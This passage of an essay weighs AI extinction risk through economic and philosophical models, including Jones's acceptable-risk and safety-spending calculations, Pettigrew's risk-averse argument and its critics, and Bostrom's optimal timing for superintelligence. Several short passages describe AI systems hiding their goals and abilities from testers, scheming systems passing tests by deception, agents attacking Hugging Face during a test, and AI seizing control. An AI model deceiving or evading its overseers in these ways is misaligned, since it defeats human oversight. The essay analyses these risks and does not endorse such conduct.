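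Ord and colleagues attribute this failure to the model, not to the underlying theory or the arithmetic. The designers understood nuclear physics and knew how much was at stake, but they left out a reaction. Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake with lithium and not with nitrogen.

That was not entirely luck. The Castle Bravo designers made a best estimate, and they counted lithium-7 as nothing because they had no reason to expect much from it. LA-602 calculated a worst case, counting poorly understood reactions at their maximum. Treating lithium-7 the same way would have produced a much higher upper limit for the yield. But a worst-case calculation can't include a process that nobody has thought of, which is why the "less simple" way of burning remained unresolved.

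### What carries over to AI

The argument from flawed analysis applies to any very low estimate of the risk from AI. The strong optimist in Cappelen and colleagues' table puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. If the reasoning behind that estimate has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 1 in 400. Very high estimates fall for the same reason. If an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 81%. Estimates in the middle of the range change less.

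Price considers another comparison, the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned against the launch, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and Price argues that managers often have to work with rough expert judgements when they can't avoid a choice. He is right that missing statistics are no reason to ignore a warning. But the *Challenger* engineers were worried about a known part on a vehicle that had flown before, so their judgement had more evidence behind it than a forecast about superintelligence.

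The physicists' strongest evidence has no counterpart in AI. Cosmic rays had already caused collisions at energies far above the LHC's. With AI, we know only that systems up to the level of those in use today haven't destroyed humanity, and developers intend each new generation to exceed that level. The only natural precedent for much greater intelligence is the human species, which, as Nielsen notes, has wiped out many others. That precedent isn't reassuring, though it is a poor guide to the size of the risk because humans evolved and AI systems are trained.

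AI also lacks a theory like the one behind LA-602. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could reduce every way of heating the air to a single comparison between energy gained and energy lost. Nobody has found a quantity that developers can measure in advance and that is always higher in a dangerous AI system than in a safe one.

Developers can still copy the layered argument used for the LHC, for example by arguing that a system has no harmful goals, that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and that people would catch it if it tried. If each layer has a 1 in 10 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. But unlike a black hole, an AI system could defeat several layers at once by hiding its goals and abilities from the people who test it. If the layers always failed together, the chance would be 1 in 10.

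## How much extinction risk would a weighing of costs and benefits accept?

Even with a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, people would still have to decide whether it was low enough to take. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied standard economic tools to that decision. He supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10% but might kill everyone. His method is a form of the finite-cost version of the principle because it treats extinction as a finite loss and compares that loss with the gain.

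Jones uses the dollar value that economists place on ordinary lives. A common figure for a 40-year-old American is about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

He then needs a utility function that covers both being richer and being dead. With today's average consumption set at 1, a year in which a person consumes c has the utility

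u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

When γ, the measure of risk aversion, is exactly 1, the second term becomes log c. Death has a utility of zero. The constant ū represents the value of being alive. Without it, every life would have negative utility when γ is above 1, and so would rank below death. Jones sets ū so that a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6, which makes ū equal to 6 for logarithmic utility, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3.

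### How long to run a dangerous machine

In Jones's first model, a society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as the 10% growth is greater than the 1% risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. The society should stop when the value reaches 10.

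With logarithmic utility, the value of a year is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c has risen by 4. People are then 55 times as rich, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of about 1 in 3. When γ is 2, the value of a year is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, the society stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

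If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the stopping point falls from 10 to 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5, so even a society with logarithmic utility should never start the AI. At 1%, the same society should run it for 40 years. Jones describes the two annual risks as "completely made up", and nobody can measure the difference of one percentage point that separates these two results.

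### One gamble

In his second model, AI carries a single chance of killing everyone when it is introduced. Jones calculates the highest chance worth accepting, so he doesn't need an estimate of the actual danger. He adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, counting each year about 2% less than the one before.

When γ is 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption for each person now alive. With AI and no disaster, it is worth about 342. The gain of 17 is 4.9% of 342, so the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 4.9%. This calculation uses the tolerable-risk formula from earlier, with figures for the gain and for what people already have. The table gives his results for other cases, including a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite at once.

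| | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones summarized the one-time gamble more loosely in slides for a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He put the acceptable extinction risk at 33% for logarithmic utility and "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. The 2023 calculation supports "2% or less" only when γ is 3.

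The acceptable risk falls so steeply because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With a γ of 2, a year of life is worth 6 units of utility today and can never be worth more than 7, however much a person consumes. Infinite wealth therefore adds at most a sixth to the value of a year, and ordinary growth of 2% would eventually provide most of that anyway. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a person with it would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer a γ above 1.

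The choice of γ matters more here than anything Jones assumes about AI's effect on growth. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), by the blogger harsimony, gives 1.5 as a typical measured value. At that value, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 10%. Such measurements come from choices about ordinary sums of money, so they are weak evidence about how people value becoming hundreds of times richer.

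The acceptable risk also depends on wealth. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 10%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 2.4%. Jones concludes that poor people and poor countries may be more willing to gamble. But his formula doesn't work for the poorest people, because it assigns zero utility to a year lived at a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700, and so implies that anyone living on less is worse off than dead.

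Aaronson's Faust parameter is an informal version of Jones's limit, and his own figure of 2% is close to Jones's for a γ of 3. The agreement means little because Jones weighs the risk against consumption, whereas Aaronson weighs it against everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The value a person gets from consumption could have a ceiling even if the value of understanding the universe does not.

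### Why the logarithm gives opposite answers

Kelly's gambler refuses any bet that could leave him with nothing, because the logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity. People in Jones's model also have logarithmic utility, but they accept a 1-in-3 chance that everyone dies. The results differ only because Jones's model assigns a finite value to extinction.

Jones gives death its own score of zero rather than treating it as life with zero consumption. A year of ordinary life scores 6 on the same scale, so each year lost to death is a loss of 6 points.

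In Jones's model with logarithmic utility, a year of life has zero value when consumption falls to about 1/400 of today's average, or $100 a year, so living on that amount is exactly as bad as dying. Living on less would be worse than death, and living on nothing would be infinitely worse. Logarithmic utility also has no upper limit, so a large enough rise in income can outweigh the loss from dying, which is a finite 6 units of utility.

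The refusal to risk ruin thus comes from the score a person gives to ruin. If Jones had scored extinction at minus infinity, every value of γ would have led to a ban on AI, which is the zero-tolerance version of the principle. Kelly's gambler could rationally risk everything on a good enough bet if a friend would always lend him $100 after a total loss.

Harsimony's post replaces the size of the population with its logarithm in Jones's model, on the grounds that the Kelly criterion avoids ruin, but it still scores extinction at zero. The acceptable risk comes out at 36%, compared with 30% in Jones's original model under the same assumptions. It falls to 8% only with a more sharply curved function of population.

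### Longer lives

Extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double to 200 years. The acceptable extinction risk would then rise from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. Jones explains that deaths from disease and from AI are "in the same units", since individuals care about their total chance of dying, whatever the cause.

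These figures assume a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Without AI, the death rate in the model stays at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would instead halve it in 50 years, the acceptable risk for a γ of 2 falls from 29% to about 20%. It would fall further if people could build a safer AI later, and Jones accepts that delay may be the best choice while the risk is still coming down.

He also accepts that his method treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Someone who agrees with Taleb and colleagues that losing everyone is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth should accept less extinction risk than his method allows.

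### People born later

Jones's 2023 model includes future generations, which models like it are often criticized for leaving out, but it gives them little weight. Welfare a century from now counts for about 14% as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years from now for about two billionths as much.

If AI affects only consumption, counting later years more heavily lowers the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 and 10% growth, the limit is 4.9% when each year counts 2% less than the one before, about 0.5% when it counts 0.1% less, and about 0.06% when it counts 0.01% less. The limit falls because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway. AI would only get them there sooner, while extinction would take away the whole future.

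Longer lives reverse this result. Jones repeats the singularity calculation with much less discounting and finds that halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 91%, even when γ is 3. This is partly because the model keeps the birth rate the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example he gives without that feature, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this.

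The example relies on a disputed ethical view, that a world with twice as many people living at once is twice as good. It also assumes that the doubling will never happen without the gamble. If people a few centuries from now could double their lifespans safely, the gamble would only bring the doubling forward by those few centuries. Concern for future generations therefore favours waiting unless the opportunity won't come again.

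### Paying to reduce the risk

In later work, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. His 2025 paper, on which the slides are based, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity, when the disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. Many experts estimate that the risk from AI is at least that high.

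His model has a single extinction risk, a 1% chance after ten years if nobody acts to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each additional year's GDP would remove half of the removable part that remained. He values a person's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives future generations no value in the baseline calculation.

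Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows how the result changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
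| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was optimal in about two-thirds of the simulations, but in a third it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it.

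The weak point of the model is that Jones has no data on the effect of the spending. His baseline for the United States alone is more than $4 trillion a year, and it's hard to see how safety research could use that much. In his slides, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. That claim would hold even if only a small part of the model were right. It also doesn't depend on concern for the distant future. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the same point about catastrophic risks in general.

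Other economists have modelled the danger over time. Jones cites a 2025 framework by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner that weighs AI's benefits against the risk of existential catastrophe. He also cites Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth may sometimes be safer because it takes humanity through the time of perils more quickly. Their argument concerns a state risk, which accumulates for as long as humanity is exposed to it, so it doesn't apply to Jones's single gamble.

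### Adopting slowly in order to learn

In Jones's model, society either uses AI or doesn't, but a real society can introduce it a little at a time. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but could also do serious harm through misuse. People learn about the harm over time. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

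If one of twenty industries adopts the technology first and it proves harmful, the damage is much smaller than if all twenty had adopted it. If it proves safe, the other nineteen have lost only some time. The case for waiting is stronger when people can't undo the damage.

One surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if its potential damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. Rapid progress increases the benefits lost by waiting, which people usually treat as a reason to hurry, but it also increases the harm from finding out too late that the technology is dangerous.

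Unregulated companies will not follow the best path if they don't pay for all the harm they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they favour taxing machine learning and also restricting its use in particular sectors.

Their argument works best for harms that start small, such as fraud or faulty medical advice. It works less well for extinction, because a system that could kill everyone might do so while only one company was using it. Gradual adoption limits that danger only if people also limit how capable the first systems are, and if weaker systems reveal something about stronger ones.

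### Aversion to risk itself

Jones also worries about whose attitude to risk will decide. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, he told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. His model represents such differences with γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Some philosophers think people can also be averse to risk in a way that has nothing to do with diminishing value.

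Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this with a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. She is sure to see 49 new species at the first, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at the second. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. Yet it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

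The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice, called risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its value is

u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by R(x), where x is the chance of doing at least that well. R rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R(x) = x², an improvement with a 50% chance counts as if it had a 25% chance, so the second nature reserve is worth only 25 species.

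The kind of risk aversion in Buchak's theory can lower the acceptable risk of extinction, but it doesn't lead to zero tolerance. If a success would make the future 5% better and extinction is the worst that can happen, expected utility allows an extinction risk of up to 4.8%. Buchak's theory, with the risk function R(x) = x², allows up to about 2.4%. Jones's limits are also above zero.

### Could extinction be the safer choice?

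Pettigrew points out that extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. Humanity could survive for a billion years in misery, for example under a small group that enslaved everyone else. Anything that helps humanity survive makes a long happy future more likely, but can also make a long miserable one more likely.

Pettigrew considers a donor who can give to a fund that works to prevent extinction and improve the future, give to a charity that works for a painless end to humanity, or keep the money. The donor values each future by its total happiness minus its suffering, where one unit is a year of extremely happy human life. The table shows Pettigrew's assumptions and the weight each future receives if R(x) = x^1.5.

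| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. The fund has the highest expected utility because the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, so donating to it adds about a billion happy years of life on average.

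A moderately risk-averse donor should instead prefer the charity that works for extinction. For this donor, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely, so making both slightly more likely does more harm than good. This holds for any exponent above 1.5, which is about the level of caution at which the birdwatcher would settle for a guaranteed 35 species.

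Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who don't mind risk. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent and can't consult the others. Five would want to go on and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because anyone making a decision for others that could seriously harm them should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak had proposed a stricter rule, that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew concludes that if many of the people affected by extinction or survival are cautious, every donor should choose as a cautious person would.

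In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that improve the long-term future. He doesn't recommend ending humanity, and he leaves open whether the fault lies in adding up happiness and suffering or somewhere else.

### Replies to Pettigrew

The result depends heavily on how unlikely the long happy future is, because a convex R shrinks small chances of a great good much more than large ones. If the miserable future is always a hundred times less likely than the happy one, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 should work against extinction once the happy future's chance exceeds about 1 in 10,000. An exponent of 2 raises that threshold to about 1 in 100. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of a long happy future can therefore be quite averse to risk and still want humanity to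 survive.

Buchak herself reached a different conclusion. According to an earlier version of Pettigrew's paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, she argued in a 2019 lecture that a fixed sum is better spent on averting extinction than on improving the health of people alive today, and better spent on their health than on raising the chance of a wonderful distant future. People applying the same theory can favour or oppose survival, depending on which outcomes they include and which one they rank worst.

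Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, question the extension to everyone. They think the lead climber should turn back because the others haven't consented to a serious danger, not because some of them are cautious. Their explanation also fits medical consent, which Pettigrew's handles badly. A doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without finding out how the patient feels about risk in general.

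They add that nobody can consistently defer to the attitudes of future people, because present choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or they can wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude will favour the other choice, because the first child's caution favours waiting and the second child's love of risk favours the gamble.

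Another of their examples casts doubt on Buchak's theory itself. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, and otherwise both become dystopias. With R(x) = x², this gamble is not worth taking on either planet. If the people on one planet wait before ending their own civilisation, they have an even chance of gaining the ability to prevent the gamble on the other planet too. Waiting looks better by their own standard, since they reject the gamble for either planet. But if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, ending their civilisation at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to reject the theory.

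In their most practical reply, they accept the aversion to risk but argue that extinction is not the way to act on it. A person who fears a long miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, reducing the chance of misery by a given amount is better if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

Realistic ways of hastening extinction would probably also make a miserable future more likely. Few people would agree to voluntary extinction, which leaves means such as war, severe climate change and faster development of dangerous AI. Each could leave survivors in terrible conditions, and an AI system might take control of humanity without wiping it out. So a risk-averse person who accepts Pettigrew's reasoning would still have a strong reason to oppose building such a system.

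## What if not building advanced AI also costs lives?

The "avoid ruin" principle gives clear advice only when one of the options is safe. The passengers in Häggström's taxi can stay on their side of the bridge. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues that humanity has no safe option, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within decades. Bostrom responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

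He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, since a player who puts the gun down is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, she can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Whether and when she should have it depends partly on her tolerance for risk and on whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

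In his working paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He states this restriction explicitly and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Nearly every dispute about the paper stems from this restriction.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it the average living person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the world's median age (just over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate, life expectancy is about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises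 life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This is the tolerable-risk formula used earlier, p < G/(V + G), with V equal to 40 years and G to 1,360.

Bostrom also gives a general condition, which allows life after a launch to be better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life is twice as good after the launch, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33% when quality stays the same and 67% when it doubles.

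Bostrom has told a reader that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The figure is only the risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy, and the model leaves out how the gains are distributed and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. The figure also falls quickly if people care less about distant years. With a discount of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the figure drops to 44%.

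### How long to wait

Like the patient, humanity might do better to wait for a safer operation. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research cuts the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying in the meantime. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × log[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. (A cut of 10% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105.) If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

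The formula compares the risk removed by waiting with the chance of dying before the launch. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes about 5 percentage points of risk. A person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing the launch, but half the time the launch would have killed him anyway, so this lowers his chance of survival by only about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%, the gain and loss from waiting another year are equal.

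The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best waits for many combinations, some of which appear here.

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
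| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

A higher initial risk is a reason to wait longer, but faster safety research can either lengthen or shorten the best wait. If research is very fast, a short wait removes nearly all the risk. If it is very slow, most people now alive would die before the risk had fallen much, so waiting gains them little. The best wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and research makes slow but real progress.

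The model's constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A yearly risk of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but across 8 billion people it would mean about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the number Bostrom cites. Most people alive today are not old and will die decades from now. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of the eight months in the table. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The assumption causes less error in the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends on total lifespan.

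Discounting usually lengthens the best wait because it reduces the value of distant centuries. With a 3% discount rate, a 50% initial risk and a 1% yearly cut in that risk, the best wait is 29 years, whereas without discounting it is best to launch at once. But discounting can also shorten the wait if life after a launch would be much better and not only longer, because an impatient person wants that better life sooner. A better life after launch does not always favour launching sooner, because it also makes reducing the risk more valuable. With a 3% discount rate and a 10% yearly cut in risk, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however good that life would be.

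Bostrom then allows for diminishing returns to extra years of life. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, even with a $10,000 bonus. He sets γ, which measures how quickly the returns diminish, to 0.26, a typical value in health economics. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. One of his examples assumes a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In that example, diminishing returns lengthen the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, when launching would still carry a risk of about 21%.

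He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results, but he tests values of γ only between 0.15 and 0.35. At a γ of 1 or more, immediate death would be infinitely bad under his formula, so an immediate launch would be unacceptable at any risk above zero. In the same way, a gambler with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would refuse any bet that could leave him with nothing.

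### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Developers can't yet launch a superintelligence, so Bostrom splits the wait into the time until the necessary AI exists and a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the actual system, and then to slow as they run out of tractable problems. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months or so, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that.

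These assumptions favour building the AI quickly and then pausing for a short time before launching it, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the AI existed today and carried a 5% risk, the best pause would be under four months. At a risk of 20% or 50% it would be about 16 months, and at 80% or more about six years. If the AI would normally take ten years to build and launching it today would carry a 20% risk, the best plan is to build it at once, if possible, and then pause for the same 16 months.

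The advice depends on the size of the burst of progress, and Bostrom offers plausible reasons for it but no measurements. If researchers could learn nearly as much from weaker systems, hurrying would gain them little safety. In the model, all the danger also comes at launch, but a system able to kill everyone might do so while researchers were still studying it. OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face during a test.

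In a further model, developers don't know how risky their system is and test it as they work. A system with a 20% risk passes a test 80% of the time. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, tests shorten the wait by two years and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers stop waiting once the system has passed often enough. Both results assume that riskier systems fail tests more often. Soares would reply that a scheming system passes by showing testers what they want to see.

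Slowing ageing could also make it less harmful to wait for advanced AI. Bostrom imagines that doctors become confident of slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then harm people now alive less than a ten-year wait would today, and safety researchers could use the extra time to reduce the risk to a minimal level. Someone moved by the 170,000 daily deaths therefore has a reason to fund research on ageing as well as a reason to hurry AI.

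### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom became known for the opposite emphasis. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and showed that even a very long delay to technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of human life on Earth, and would justify almost any delay shorter than that. In the 2026 model, when the risk is around 5%, cutting it by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about five months.

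The two papers don't contradict each other, because the conclusions of each are conditional on a different view of who counts morally. Bostrom writes in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He regards it as one caucus in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories are each given some weight.

Giving even modest weight to future generations changes the advice. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

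A commenter on the paper objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. On Bostrom's figures, a 3% chance of success would have been enough to justify the gamble. If even a few generations had taken it, people today would almost certainly not exist. This is a strong objection to using the person-affecting view alone, but it leaves open how much weight the view should have alongside others.

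Another commenter defended the restriction as close to what people care about. Birth rates are falling worldwide, politicians argue mostly about the living, and a study by Schubert and colleagues found that people asked in the plainest terms did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. This evidence suggests that most people give distant generations little weight, but it doesn't show that they give them none, which is what the model assumes.

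### Everyone's death and the end of humanity

The surgery comparison changes whose ruin is at stake. Death is ruin for an individual, and at present it is certain. The heart patient will die within months if she refuses the operation. But ordinary deaths are not ruin for humanity, because other people have always carried on.

The economics blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that the difference matters. He describes extinction as merely "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and he would rather accept a substantial risk of it than stop AI. He thinks people who never exist lose nothing. Like Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, he points out that present choices affect which people will exist in the future.

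A reader of Decker replied that if only the living matter, bringing all their deaths forward is a very serious harm. On Bostrom's figures, each person would lose 40 years on average. Decker's description also fits any murder, since every murder victim would have died eventually. The argument about future people is harder to answer, but it shows only that extinction wrongs no particular future person. Someone can accept that and still think a world without people is far worse than one where people go on living.

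Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of people who die. His formula therefore gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 240 million long lives. One reader thought that nearly everyone would find the second launch horrifying, and that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should find the first one worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

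Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers match. He also pointed out that the lottery leaves the survivors and the dead with radically unequal fates. Both points are objections to the lottery, so they don't make the other launch more attractive.

### Who is the patient?

A heart patient chooses the risk of surgery for herself, but launching advanced AI would expose 8 billion people to the risk. In Bostrom's model, those people's interests differ greatly. Suppose safety research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year. A very old person with a 10% yearly risk of dying would gain life expectancy from an immediate launch if the launch risk were below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of dying is 0.07%, loses almost nothing by waiting another year, and should keep waiting as long as the launch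 risk is falling and she stays that healthy.

Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and expects people who are old, ill or poor to prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of justice do, would therefore usually favor launching sooner. The main exception he considers is the "full cup" view, on which a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from living longer. He rejects this view, partly because very old people don't seem to share it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

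In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He offers no survey, but he thinks the average person, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept to live to 1,000, would most likely react with disbelief at the question rather than name a percentage. Decker also offers no survey, but believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

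Bostrom expects people's wishes for their families to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because the opposite wish is less common.

Häggström also complains that the paper contains "not a word about consent", the central requirement of his own 2025 paper. He now specifies that a launch should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but an analysis of the tradeoffs can still help her make it, and that the same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide.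 This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that a developer can't treat the result as permission to launch, just as a surgeon can't treat an estimate of the odds as permission to operate.

Häggström suspects that readers will treat Bostrom's analysis as an authorisation for haste anyway. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the argument. Bostrom says that his analysis implies no particular policy and that a badly designed pause could do harm in many ways. But he then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot, and hurried readers will probably remember that phrase better than the disclaimer.

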